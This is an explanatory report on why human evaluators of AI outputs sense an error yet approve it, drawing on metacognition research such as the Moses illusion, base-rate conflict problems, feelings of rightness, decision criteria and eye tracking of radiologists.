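# Why human evaluators sense an AI error and still approve it

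## What does it mean to sense an error and still approve it?

Developers of AI systems depend on people to judge what the systems produce. These evaluators include people paid to compare answers, people who read through attempts to make a system misbehave, and people who allow or block an AI's actions while it works. Each evaluator submits a verdict, such as "A is better", "safe" or "approve". An evaluator can submit a verdict while suspecting that it is wrong, and if only the verdict is recorded, that doubt is lost. Psychologists study this kind of doubt as part of metacognition, which is the mind's monitoring of its own judgments and the control it exercises based on that monitoring.

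In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a paid rater compares two AI answers about whether a common blood-pressure drug disturbs sleep. Answer A is cleanly written and cites a 2021 trial for its main figure. Answer B is shorter and clumsier and gives no figure. The rater hesitates briefly at the citation in A because the title sounds like that of a trial of something else. Opening it would take a few minutes. The rater clicks "A is better" without opening it and goes on to the next pair. The trial never measured sleep, and B was the more accurate answer.

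People seem to treat citations roughly this way. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how far they trusted each reply. Some replies carried links, and for part of the group these were taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the links on only 193 of the 1,976 replies that had any. They trusted replies with links more than replies without, even when the links were random, though they trusted replies with valid links more than those with random ones. These participants were chatbot users who hadn't been hired to compare answers, and voting between paired answers is closer to the rater's job. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 such votes and, for some 800 conversations, used a language model to check whether each cited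 page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with winning the vote (a coefficient of 0.285 in the study's statistical model), and irrelevant citations almost as strongly (0.273). This is a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant links may have had other qualities that voters liked.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. In its analysis of researchers' votes on pairs of cited scientific answers, voters leaned slightly towards answers with fewer citations. In the smaller of two datasets, 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, they also marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. An answer with one standard deviation more mismatches than its rival was about ten percentage points less likely to win. But a reader can spot that flaw on the page,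 whereas they would have to open the source to find the flaw in the invented case.

A vote alone does not show whether the voter hesitated. Hou and colleagues write that the reason for a preference is generally unknown, "perhaps even to the assessors themselves".

### Four routes to the same click

The rater's click is compatible with at least four different histories.

Without the one-second pause, the rater in the story would simply have missed the error. The title looked fine and the paragraph read well, so the rater would have had no doubt to record at the time or report when asked later.

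In the version where the rater pauses, the doubt may have been real but faint. The rater noticed that the title was a little off, but chose A because the clear structure and useful figure outweighed that doubt. If asked to rate their confidence, the rater might have put 70%, compared with 95% for an easier pair.

Alternatively, the rater may have noticed the title and then explained the doubt away, reasoning that trials often have odd titles and that this one probably tracked sleep as a side effect. Little doubt remained by the time the rater approved the answer. A confidence question asked at that point would miss the doubt that the same question would have picked up when the rater first paused.

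Lastly, the rater may have knowingly approved the error, clicking A despite being fairly certain that the citation was bad, because they were falling behind on the hourly quota or the guidelines seemed to reward detail. The psychologist Jane Risen uses the term "acquiescence" more generally for keeping a judgment one recognises to be wrong.

This report is about evaluators who doubted an AI output but approved it anyway. Missed errors are also a serious problem, but they matter here only as an alternative explanation to rule out before claiming that an evaluator had a doubt.

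Reasoning researchers have drawn similar distinctions. In *What makes us think?*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) use problems like this one: a study has 995 nurses and 5 doctors in it, and Paul, picked at random, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he a nurse or a doctor? The description suggests a doctor, but the numbers heavily favour a nurse. In their model, both answers can come to mind without effort, "doctor" usually faster. People who don't detect the conflict between the answers accept "doctor" with only cursory thought. People who do detect it think harder, and may then either override "doctor" or look for reasons to keep it, which the researchers call rationalisation. So a wrong answer can come from a conflict that nobody noticed or one that somebody noticed and argued away. In *The whys and whens of individual differences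 in thinking biases*, De Neys and Bonnefon (2013) sort explanations of biased thinking into failures of storage, monitoring and inhibition. These are, roughly, lacking the relevant knowledge, having it but overlooking the conflict, and seeing the conflict but failing to hold back the first answer.

Neither scheme has a separate category for knowingly approving an error, and the routes overlap. A rater who half-believes an excuse has partly explained the doubt away and partly let other considerations outweigh it. How often people who end up wrong noticed a problem at all is a question for experiments.

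### Monitoring and control

A framework from memory research helps explain how a person can notice an error and do nothing about it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide mental work into two levels. At the object level, a person reads, remembers or reasons. At the meta-level, the person keeps a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down, which can start, continue or stop an action. For the rater, sensing that the citation looks odd is monitoring, while opening the source, switching to B or skipping the pair would be control.

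Control, like speaking into a telephone handset, gives no information about what is happening at the other end, so the framework needs monitoring as a separate part. Nelson and Narens call monitoring logically independent of control, though they allow that the two may not always be independent psychologically. They also describe systems that have only one of the two. A "spylike mechanism" has information about the system but no power over it. An evaluator who spots a bad citation but can only choose "A" or "B", and has no time to look anything up, is in something like that position. The reverse case is control without feedback, and a rater who opens every tenth source on a fixed schedule, suspicious or not, would be an example.

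Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, found that people who may withhold answers report their memories much more accurately than people who must answer every question, though they usually report less. Both groups presumably sensed which memories were shaky, but only the people who could withhold answers were free to act on that doubt.

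Monitoring can also fail, and from outside this looks the same as sensing a problem and not acting on it. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people were told to study each item for as long as they needed to be sure of recalling it. On the test they recalled 49% of the items. They may have felt surer than they should have, or they may have felt unsure and stopped anyway. The score alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Likewise, a log of approvals that later turned out to be wrong isn't enough to tell whether the evaluators missed the errors or sensed them and approved anyway.

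Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, extend the framework from memory to reasoning and problem solving. They compare monitoring to a thermostat that reads the temperature in the background and can switch on the furnace. They give three possible reasons why people who could find the right answer don't reconsider a wrong one. The first answer may feel so right that no signal to think again arises, which is a monitoring problem. In the other two cases, monitoring works well enough but the person still doesn't reconsider, either because a weak feeling of rightness meets the standard they are aiming for or because getting the answer right isn't worth the extra time and effort to them.

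An "I don't know" button does not always stop people from submitting answers they doubt. Ackerman and Thompson report that people sometimes submit solutions with only about 20% confidence in them, even when they could have opted out. They also discuss experiments in which people felt more strongly that they had just made an error after wrong answers than after right ones. Participants had no chance to revise their answers, so it remained unclear whether the feeling would have led them to correct anything.

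### The decision criterion

Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, review the same AI-written change to a payment program. Both think there is about a 20% chance that it contains a serious bug. Ana rejects a change if she thinks that chance is 10% or more, while Ben rejects only at 40% or more. So Ana rejects this change and Ben approves it, even though they are equally suspicious. They differ in their decision criterion, the level of suspicion at which an evaluator switches from approving to rejecting.

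The right criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *s* be the evaluator's estimate of the chance that the work is bad, *M* the harm from approving bad work and *F* the harm from rejecting good work. Rejecting has the lower expected harm when *s* × *M* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *F*, that is, when *s* is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a bug in the payment program would do nine times as much harm as a needless rejection, the criterion should be 10%, and Ana is right. Ben's 40% would be right if the bug did only one and a half times as much harm. Approving work despite some doubt is therefore not always a mistake. If Ben's 20% is accurate, four out of five such approvals will turn out fine. But "approve" looks the same in the log at 20% suspicion as at 1%, and whoever reads it later may have a different *M* in mind.

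Real people's criteria vary a lot. In *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* (Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues, 2016), 250 psychology students acted as doctors. They memorised the symptoms of a fictitious virus and its mutations, diagnosed 16 patients, rated their confidence in each diagnosis, and then either treated the patient or ordered a blood test. From these choices the researchers calculated the confidence at which each student switched to treating. The average was 52.85%, with a range from 10.15% to 96.67%. This means the boldest student would treat a patient despite almost 90% doubt, while the most cautious would hold off at little more than 3%. The extreme values are probably noisy, since each student saw only 16 patients, and no real patients were at risk, but the spread is wide enough to make the story of Ana and Ben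 plausible.

Jackson and colleagues argue that people do not differ reliably in how well their confidence separates their good judgments from their bad ones. They find the stable differences in how confident people are overall and how confident they need to be before acting on a judgment. If that carries over to evaluators, some of the disagreement between two raters comes from these differences rather than from what either of them noticed. The threshold for acting can also fall as a person works. In a model that Ackerman and Thompson describe, people who have been working on a problem for a while become willing to give answers they would have held back at the start.

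When a rater compares two answers, the criterion is less clear-cut because rejecting A means endorsing B. The rater will choose B only if their doubt about A's citation outweighs A's other advantages, which can be large when A is polished.

### What the verdicts are used for

A preference label records which of two AI answers a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers use these labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the AI to produce answers that score well. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 1 in A's favour means about 73%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, and in the basic formula every pair carries the same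 weight.

Liu and colleagues describe a pair of answers in which one model named Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that it would be wise to check. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, and few informed people would hesitate over that choice. The label from the blood-pressure case has the same form and weight, and it pushes the scores towards answers that share A's features, including the odd citation.

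Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out whether it will do something harmful. A red-team reviewer reads the resulting exchange and judges whether the attack worked, for example whether a reply would really help somebody commit a crime or only looks as if it would. At an approval step, an AI agent waits for a person to allow its next action, such as sending a payment or deleting files. A wrong approval takes effect immediately, whereas a wrong preference label is one among thousands. Errors in those labels partly cancel out if they vary in direction, but not if they all favor polished responses.

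### Doubting one's own answer and doubting someone else's

Most of the laboratory tasks behind these ideas ask people to produce an answer and then measure how sure they are of it. Evaluators judge an answer that someone or something else produced. In the problem about Paul, the doubt comes from a conflict between two answers in one person's mind. An evaluator who receives a finished answer may never think of the alternative, so any doubt has to come from somewhere else, such as background knowledge, an odd detail or the other answer on the screen. Evaluators would then miss errors more often than people in the laboratory tasks do. But people may also examine a stranger's work more closely than their own, which would have the opposite effect.

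A few tasks come closer to the evaluator's position. In one described by Ackerman and Thompson, people saw anagrams, equations and word puzzles, each followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions more often when these appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem rather than 150 or 300, whether or not the solutions were right. So people's feeling that an answer is correct can be misplaced even when the answer is given to them. But an AI answer may run to several pages with forty citations, far longer than the word or two that solves an anagram. Laboratory work like this can show that people are able to sense an error and let it pass, but it gives little basis for estimating how often paid raters, red-team reviewers or people at an approval step do so.

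## Do people who endorse a wrong answer register that something is off?

Psychologists study this by giving people two versions of the same problem and asking how sure they are of each answer. In the problem about Paul, the numbers favour "nurse" but his posh suburb suggests "doctor", so researchers call it a conflict problem. The no-conflict version swaps the numbers, to 995 doctors and 5 nurses, so that both clues favour "doctor". People who overlook the numbers should answer "doctor" to both with equal confidence. If they instead feel less sure of "doctor" in the conflict version, they have probably picked up something from the numbers, even if they couldn't say what. Researchers call this drop in confidence error sensitivity.

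In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) measured confidence because earlier measures had disagreed. In one earlier study, people thought aloud while solving problems in which a stereotype conflicted with the group sizes. Those who went with the stereotype hardly ever mentioned the group sizes, as if they had never considered them. Yet in a brain-scanning study, a region that researchers associate with detecting conflict was more active during such problems, even when people answered them wrongly. A brain region can respond to a conflict without the person feeling any less sure, so De Neys and his co-authors asked people how confident they were.

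In their first experiment, 247 psychology undergraduates in Belgium each solved six problems like Paul's, three with the conflict and three without. After each problem they rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. Each description appeared with conflicting numbers for half of the students and with agreeing numbers for the other half, so the descriptions could not explain a difference in the results. The students got only 20% of the conflict problems right, compared with 95% of the others. They were about 10 percentage points less confident on the conflict problems, and the drop was just as large when the researchers counted only the wrong answers.

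The second experiment described Bill as unimaginative and good at mathematics in school, then asked whether he was more likely to play in a rock band or to be an accountant who plays in a rock band. The second option fits the description better, but it can't be more likely, because every accountant who plays in a rock band also plays in a rock band. In the no-conflict version, the first option was that Bill is an accountant. Another 147 students solved one problem of each kind. They got 24% of the conflict problems right, and their confidence was again about 10 points lower on these than on the no-conflict ones, including when they answered wrongly.

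People who see several such problems might notice the trick, so De Neys and colleagues also looked at just the first problem each student solved. The drop was still clear for problems like Paul's, but it was weaker for problems like Bill's and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In a third experiment, 109 pupils aged about 13 and 126 aged about 16 worked on both kinds of problem. The older group's confidence dropped by 10 points on conflict problems and the younger group's by only 4. On the first problem of Paul's kind, 13-year-olds who answered wrongly were 83% confident, while classmates who got a no-conflict problem were 82% confident. Among the 16-year-olds, the figures were 67% and 82%. Each of these averages comes from fewer than 30 pupils, but they suggest that people can fall for a trap without doubting their answer.

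### Doubt or good judgment?

De Neys and his co-authors think that people sense the clash and try to hold back the tempting answer, but fail. They also discuss the possibility that people consider the numbers but find the description more persuasive, much as a rater might find a citation slightly odd but decide that the answer's other qualities outweigh it. Both explanations predict lower confidence. The researchers lean towards the first because, in an earlier experiment, people were slower to recognise words related to the tempting answer after solving a conflict problem. This happened even when they had given that answer, as though they had been trying to push it out of mind.

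Lower confidence might also reflect good judgment, since the "wrong" answer to a problem like Paul's can be right. Based on the numbers alone, "nurse" is 199 times as likely as "doctor". "Doctor" becomes the better answer if the description is more than 199 times as likely to fit a doctor as a nurse. Living in a posh suburb is unlikely to be such strong evidence, and De Neys and his co-authors chose descriptions that were only moderately telling. But the case against "doctor" is much weaker when the numbers are less extreme.

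Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023) used moderate base rates in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*. In one example, a study contains 700 nurses and 300 writers, and a person picked at random is creative. The 63 students in the experiment went with the stereotype on about 90% of the conflict problems. When they did, they took 5.0 seconds to answer, compared with 3.6 seconds on no-conflict problems, and were less confident. The researchers take this as evidence that people detect the conflict even when the numbers are less striking. Earlier experiments had given mixed results. But "writer" is the better answer here if writers are more than two and a third times as likely as nurses to be called creative, which seems quite possible. A student who chose "writer" with slightly reduced confidence may have been reasoning well, so an experiment meant to show that people sense their errors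 needs problems where the answers they choose are clearly wrong.

### False premises in fluent sentences

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, people usually answer "two", even though many of them know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is the closest laboratory match to reading a fluent AI answer with a false detail, because the sentence reads smoothly and the reader usually knows enough to catch the mistake.

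In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) gave 100 Americans 20 multiple-choice trivia questions. Ten had a false premise, such as a question about who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. Every question included the options "Don't know" and "This question can't be answered in this form", and the latter was correct for the ten with a false premise. The instructions explained the difference between these two options and warned that some questions were impossible to answer.

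The experiment used a two-response design, in which people answered the same question twice. They had five seconds to give their first answer while remembering the positions of four crosses on a grid, which left little capacity for careful thought. They then rated their confidence and reconsidered the question with no time limit and nothing to remember.

On the first attempt, people answered 89.1% of the undistorted questions correctly but only 20.4% of the distorted ones. Their confidence averaged 72.1% when they got a distorted question wrong and 90.3% when they got an undistorted one right. In a second experiment, Beucler and his co-authors cut the time limit to four seconds and made the memory task harder, and the confidence gap hardly changed. So the doubt does not seem to depend on slow, careful thinking, although the researchers accept that they can't rule out all deliberation.

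| Fast answers in the Moses experiments | Confidence when wrong on distorted questions | Confidence when right on undistorted questions | "Don't know" as a share of wrong answers to distorted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (100 people) | 72.1% | 90.3% | 8.7% |
| Experiment 2 (100 people, less time) | 70.7% | 87.0% | 8.9% |
| Experiment 3, close impostor such as Moses (103 people) | 74.3% | 89.2% | 7.4% in both groups together |
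| Experiment 3, looser impostor such as Goliath (97 people) | 73.4% | 88.8% | |

People who got a distorted question wrong rarely chose "Don't know". In Experiment 1, 86% of the wrong first answers were the one that would have been right without the distortion, such as "two". A person who is 72% sure of "two" has good reason to choose it over "Don't know" when the aim is to get as many questions right as possible, so the choice doesn't show that they were hiding their doubt. An evaluator with an "unsure" button may reason the same way, in which case the button will record only the strongest doubts.

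People were much less confident when they didn't know the answer. In Experiment 1, their confidence averaged 39.7% when they got an undistorted question wrong, over 30 points lower than when an impostor had misled them. If this carries over to AI output, low confidence will signal subjects evaluators know little about much more reliably than false details that resemble something they know.

Even with more time, people got 64% of the distorted questions wrong on the second attempt, and about four in five of the wrong first answers stayed wrong. In Experiment 1, the statistical model's estimates of initial confidence, converted from odds to percentages, were about 80% for people who answered an undistorted question correctly both times, 76% for those who kept a wrong answer to a distorted question, and 45% for those who later corrected one. The model shows smaller gaps than the plain averages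 do, with an overall drop of about 8 points instead of 18. People who later corrected their answer therefore had much more doubt at the start than people who kept it. Among those who kept it, the drop in confidence in Experiment 1 was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded "Don't know" responses (p = .07).

Evaluators who approve an error after thinking it over are like the people who kept their wrong answer, who had shown only a little doubt. When raters give only a first answer, their mistakes will also include some that they strongly doubted and would have corrected on a second look.

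The third experiment tested whether a more obvious error produces more doubt in the people who miss it. Some participants were asked about Goliath, instead of Moses, taking the animals onto the Ark. Among fast answers, 28.9% were correct on these easier distorted questions, compared with 13.5% on the harder ones. But people who missed the easier impostor were about as confident as those who missed the harder one. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller one. Across individual questions, the researchers found some signs that people were surer of their wrong answers when the impostor was harder to spot. This pattern was not significant in Experiment 2, and in Experiment 3 it lost significance when "Don't know" responses were excluded.

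### Lower confidence or awareness of error?

Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, argues that people who realise they are wrong should report low confidence, "and not just lower". A confidence rating of 72% is lower than 90%, but it is still high. The test consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, the price of a bat and a ball comes to $1.10 in total, with the bat priced $1 above the ball. When asked for the ball's price, most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

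Mata's first two studies compared the test with ordinary general-knowledge questions, which have no built-in trap. The participants, 59 and then 90 students in Heidelberg, rated their confidence from 1 to 9. When they fell for a trap, their confidence averaged 6.82 in the first study and 6.56 in the second, not significantly lower than the 7.11 and 6.72 for correct answers to general-knowledge questions. Wrong answers to those questions averaged only 4.35 and 4.09. As in the Moses experiments, people were much better at recognizing when they lacked an answer than when a tempting one had misled them.

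The third study used only arithmetic, because comparing arithmetic puzzles with general knowledge mixes two subjects. Some problems had a trap and others required only a calculation, such as finding the price of a piece of fruit when the fruit and a cake together cost $8.47 and the cake costs $6.71. About 100 people took part online. Their confidence averaged 6.27 when they fell for a trap and 5.37 when they got a plain calculation wrong.

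The fourth study, with 139 students in Lisbon, came closest to the method of De Neys and his co-authors. It used 20 problems, including some Moses-type questions, each with a trap version and a version in which the tempting answer was right. Mata's own data contain the usual drop in confidence, from an average of 7.05 for right answers to the versions without a trap to 6.27 for wrong answers to the trap versions. The dispute is about what the drop means, since in all four studies the confidence of people who fell for the traps was still clearly above 5, the midpoint of the scale.

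Mata also doubts that the drop has to come from sensing an error. Changing a problem to remove its trap can change other features too, and people may react to those. This could apply to the Moses question. "Moses" goes with "Ark" a little less readily than "Noah" does, which might make a reader slightly less sure without making them suspect that the question is false. Beucler and colleagues write that the sensitivity they found "does not necessarily equate with conscious error detection".

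There is also some evidence that people who fall for a trick question don't have the right answer in mind. Mata describes an earlier study that showed participants the correct answer after they had responded, but presented it only as a possible answer. Those who had answered wrongly became much less confident in their answers. Seeing the correct answer should have made less difference if they had already been considering it. A rater who compares two AI answers sees an alternative, so they may find more reason to doubt than someone who reviews a single answer.

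Mata's midpoint test seems too strict a measure of doubt for evaluators. It counts people as doubting only if they think their answer is more likely wrong than right, and people who thought so would often give another answer if they had one. Much weaker doubt can be enough for an evaluator to reject a change. Ana, the cautious reviewer of payment code, rejects a change if she sees a 10% chance of a serious bug, while Ben rejects only at 40%. If 72% confidence means a 28% chance of being wrong, Ana would reject the change and Ben would still approve it.

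The objection is much stronger against the claim that people know they are wrong. All the answers behind that 72% were wrong, so the people who gave them were badly overconfident, and a drop of 10 or 18 points is weak evidence that they recognised an error. The experiments support the more modest claim that people who give a wrong answer are, on average, somewhat less sure of it than they would be without the trap.

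### From an average to a single judgment

The same average drop in confidence can come from very different patterns of doubt. An average drop of 18 points could mean that everyone who fell for the Moses illusion lost 18 points, or that one person in five went from 90% to zero and the rest felt no doubt. The Moses results fall between these extremes, with strong doubt in the minority who later corrected themselves and little in the rest.

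About 70% of the students in the first experiment by De Neys and his co-authors were less confident when they gave a wrong answer to a conflict problem than on the no-conflict problems. In Mata's fourth study the figure was about 75%. These are rough estimates from the published test statistics, and they assume that the differences between people follow a bell curve. For the other 25 to 30%, confidence stayed the same or rose. Some of them may have shown a drop on a different set of problems, because confidence ratings vary and De Neys's students answered only three problems of each kind.

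These estimates compare a person's wrong answers with the same person's answers to problems without a trap. The rater in the blood-pressure case never judges a version of answer A with a sound citation, so a single rating of 72% might reflect suspicion about the citation, unfamiliarity with blood-pressure drugs or a habit of rating cautiously. Comparing ratings across many pairs can help identify a cautious rater, but it won't show what caused the doubt about this pair.

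A person's confidence can also be a poor guide to which of their own answers are wrong. On the trap problems in Mata's fourth study, confidence averaged 6.86 for right answers and 6.27 for wrong ones. By the same bell-curve estimate, over a third of the participants were at least as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Sending only the low-confidence answers to a second reviewer would therefore miss many errors and include many correct answers.

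Mata also looked at who was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The analysis gives each person two scores. The control score measures how far the person can set a tempting answer aside. It equals the share of no-conflict problems the person gets right minus the share of conflict problems the person gets wrong. Because the tempting answer is right on no-conflict problems and wrong on conflict problems, someone who always gives it has a control score of zero. The second score measures how strongly tempting answers pull when control fails. It equals the share of conflict problems answered wrongly, divided by one minus the control score. On average, the Lisbon students got 84% of the no-conflict problems right and 68% of the conflict problems wrong, which gives a control score of about 0.16 and a pull of about 0.81.

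Students with more control showed a larger gap in confidence between their right and wrong answers to the trap problems (a correlation of 0.22), and students who felt more pull showed a smaller one (−0.24). If evaluators are similar, those who most often fall for a polished error will also tend to give the least useful warning of it. But these correlations account for only about 5% of the differences between people, and Jackson and colleagues, in the study of the fictitious virus, argued that people do not differ reliably in how well they sense their own errors. The evidence is too weak to justify choosing evaluators by this ability.

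### Radiologists who look at a nodule and miss it

Eye tracking lets researchers study one missed error at a time, and they have used it with radiologists for decades. Like evaluators, radiologists inspect material they did not produce and decide whether something is wrong with it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early study in which Kundel and Nodine recorded where radiologists looked as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be an early sign of cancer.

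Kundel and Nodine sorted the errors by how long the radiologist's gaze had rested on or near the nodule. If the gaze never landed there, they counted a search error. If it landed there for less than 600 milliseconds, they assumed that the radiologist had not picked out the nodule from the background and counted a recognition error. If it stayed longer, they assumed that the radiologist had picked out the nodule but wrongly decided that it was nothing to report, and counted a decision error. About 30% of the errors were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so in roughly 70% of cases the radiologist had looked at or near the nodule but did not report it.

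Later studies measured dwell time, the total time a person spends looking at one area. In *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, Van De Luecht and Reed (2021) reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules. They found that readers looked at 65% of missed nodules for more than one second, and that they spent an average of 3.10 seconds on the missed nodules they did look at. Readers made between 50% and 80% of their correct decisions to pass over healthy tissue within the first second. They therefore looked at many of the missed nodules for longer than they looked at most healthy tissue, which is why some researchers have tried showing readers where they had lingered.

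In contrast, Van De Luecht and Reed report average dwell times of only 0.31 and 0.48 seconds on missed nodules in studies that varied how many abnormal images readers expected to see. A typical miss in these studies would count as a recognition error under Kundel and Nodine's cut-off, with little sign that the reader had considered the nodule. The studies in the review also differed in their equipment, images and nodule sizes, and several of the early ones had only two or three readers. Kundel and Nodine's 45% is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often inspectors in general see a problem and dismiss it.

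The cut-off is also open to dispute. Kundel and Nodine used 600 milliseconds and another group used 1,000, so an 800-millisecond look would count as a decision error in the first study and a recognition error in the second. Brunyé and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people also look longer at things they find hard to make out. A long look may mean that the reader recognised the nodule and dismissed it, or never worked out what it was. In one study of chest X-rays, readers looked longer at healthy spots they wrongly reported as nodules than at real nodules they correctly reported.

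This objection is weaker if the question is whether the reader had any doubt, since a reader who struggles to make out a spot may well be unsure about it. But a long look can't show how strong that doubt was, or whether the reader was thinking about the possible nodule or about a rib lying across it.

Even a reader who has recognised a nodule may not report it. Brunyé and his co-authors describe research in which readers who had found one nodule still detected others, but their willingness to report them changed. In the terms used for Ana and Ben, their decision criterion had moved.

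Brunyé and his co-authors suggest combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as changes in pupil size or what readers say aloud or mark when they recognise something. A radiologist who says "that could be a nodule, but I think it's a blood vessel" has expressed a specific doubt and a reason for dismissing it. A three-second look at the same spot could reflect the same reasoning, or the radiologist could still have been trying to work out what was there.

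## What makes a wrong answer feel right?

People who fell for the Moses question were still more than 70% sure of their answers on average. Thompson (2010), in *Instinct vs Reason*, explains such confidence by splitting an intuition into the answer itself and a judgment of how right it feels, which Thompson calls the feeling of rightness. Thompson argues that this feeling determines how likely a person is to think further. On this account, the rater in the blood-pressure case would not open the citation because "A is better" felt right enough.

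### How the feeling affects rethinking

Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook tested the idea in *Intuition, reason, and metacognition* (2011), using the two-response design that the Moses experiments later adopted. People gave a first answer, rated how right it felt, and then reconsidered it. Sixty people drew inferences from "if ... then" statements, 48 worked on a three-term variant, 128 solved problems like the one about Paul, and 64 judged syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). In all four experiments, the weaker the feeling of rightness, the longer people spent rethinking and the more often they changed their answer.

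Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) measured this link in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*. In their first experiment, 40 students judged 48 syllogisms twice each and rated how right their first answers felt on a 7-point scale. The first answers they later changed averaged 3.86, compared with 5.35 for those they kept. They spent about 20 seconds rethinking when they changed an answer and about 11 when they didn't. A second experiment with another 40 students gave similar results. These are correlations, and a hard problem could both weaken the feeling and lengthen the thinking without one causing the other.

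How right an answer feels is an unreliable guide to whether it is right. Ackerman and Thompson describe the correlation between confidence and accuracy as modest on simple tasks, citing the 2011 experiments, and report that it may be zero on hard tasks. One of their examples helps to show why. If some artists are beekeepers and all chemists are artists, it doesn't follow that some beekeepers are chemists, because the artists who keep bees may not include any chemists. But the conclusion repeats the "some" from the first premise, and people seem to use that kind of match as a shortcut, which gives the same feeling whether or not the argument is valid. Thompson and her co-authors found that people judged matching conclusions faster, felt surer of those judgments and reconsidered them less.

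Rethinking may not help much either. Stewart and colleagues' students got about 60% of the problems right at first and 62% to 63% after reconsidering. Those scores may be off, though, because the paper mislabels two of its sample problems. One has the premises "no puppies are cobras" and "some snakes are cobras", and the paper labels the conclusion that some snakes are not puppies as invalid, though it follows. The other is an invalid argument about butterflies that the paper labels as valid. If the researchers used the same labels for scoring, they marked some right answers as wrong. The confidence ratings and rethinking times don't depend on the scoring.

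### From first impression to stopping

Ackerman and Thompson place the feeling of rightness in a longer sequence of judgments. Suppose Ana, the cautious reviewer, opens another AI-written change to the payment program. Before reading closely, she gets a sense of whether she can assess it at all (an "initial judgment of solvability"). If she barely knows the programming language, she may pass the change to a colleague. Otherwise a first verdict comes to mind, perhaps "this looks fine", along with a feeling of rightness. She approves the change if that feeling is strong; otherwise she keeps reading, and her confidence shifts as she works out what the code does. Eventually she submits a verdict, with some final level of confidence, or gives up. If she gives up, she may still judge whether somebody else could assess the change, which could affect whether she asks for help.

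Ana can misjudge her progress at any of these points, because people have to rely on cues to judge whether their reasoning is correct, often without knowing which cues they're using. For example, people judge anagrams they can pronounce, such as HIWEN, to be easier than ones they can't, such as HNWEI, even though the pronounceable ones are harder to solve.

Word puzzles provide some of the evidence that people accept lower confidence in an answer the longer they work on it. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, gave 44 students puzzles that showed three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", and asked for a fourth that combines with each of them ("apple"). The students rated their confidence after three seconds and then every 15 seconds until they answered. Their confidence rose as they worked on a puzzle, but they were still least confident in the answers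 that took longest. Ackerman sorted each student's puzzles into four groups by speed. On the second-fastest group of puzzles, the students' first ratings averaged 33% and they kept working, but on the slowest group they submitted answers with an average confidence of 33%.

Half of the students could also press a "don't know" button. Nineteen of these 22 used it, after almost a minute on average, but they too still submitted low-confidence answers after long attempts.

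Settling for less confidence can be reasonable after a long effort. Someone who is 33% sure after three seconds can reasonably expect to do better by continuing, but if they are still 33% sure after a long struggle, they have learned that more thought isn't helping much. But if evaluators behave the same way, a reviewer near the end of a long check may approve work despite a level of suspicion that would have kept them reading at the start.

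Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, added a rule for giving up. In three experiments with 596 people, the level of confidence at which people opted out did not depend on how long they had been thinking, what incentives they had, or whether the option was worded as "don't know", "skip" or "help". How often they opted out varied by task. In an earlier study that Ackerman cites, people opted out of about 25% of the word puzzles but only 7% of trick problems like the bat-and-ball problem, even though their success rate on the trick problems was only about 35%. That fits the Moses experiments, in which people who missed the false premise rarely chose "Don't know".

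### Three kinds of ease

Fluency is the ease with which someone reads, processes or thinks of something. An answer can be fluent because it comes to mind quickly, a text because it is easy to read, and a claim because it is familiar. The evidence for these three kinds of fluency differs, though researchers have sometimes treated them as versions of one effect.

Answers that come to mind quickly tend to feel right, whether or not they are, but the effect can be small. In both of Stewart and colleagues' experiments, the average correlation between the time a student took to start responding and how right the answer felt was −0.17, so speed accounted for about 3% of the variation in how right a student's answers felt.

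Stewart and his co-authors mainly wanted to know whether the delay that matters comes before or after a person thinks of the answer. On half of the trials they slowed the mouse pointer, which added about three seconds between choosing an answer and entering it. If people judged their answers by the total time taken, the delayed ones should have felt less right. The average ratings were almost the same, at 5.10 with the slow pointer and 5.12 without it in the first experiment, and 4.48 and 4.57 in the second. The ease of finding an answer seems to matter more than the time it takes to submit it, although the students may have ignored the delay because it was obviously artificial. A slow "approve" button would probably do little by itself to make a reviewer less sure.

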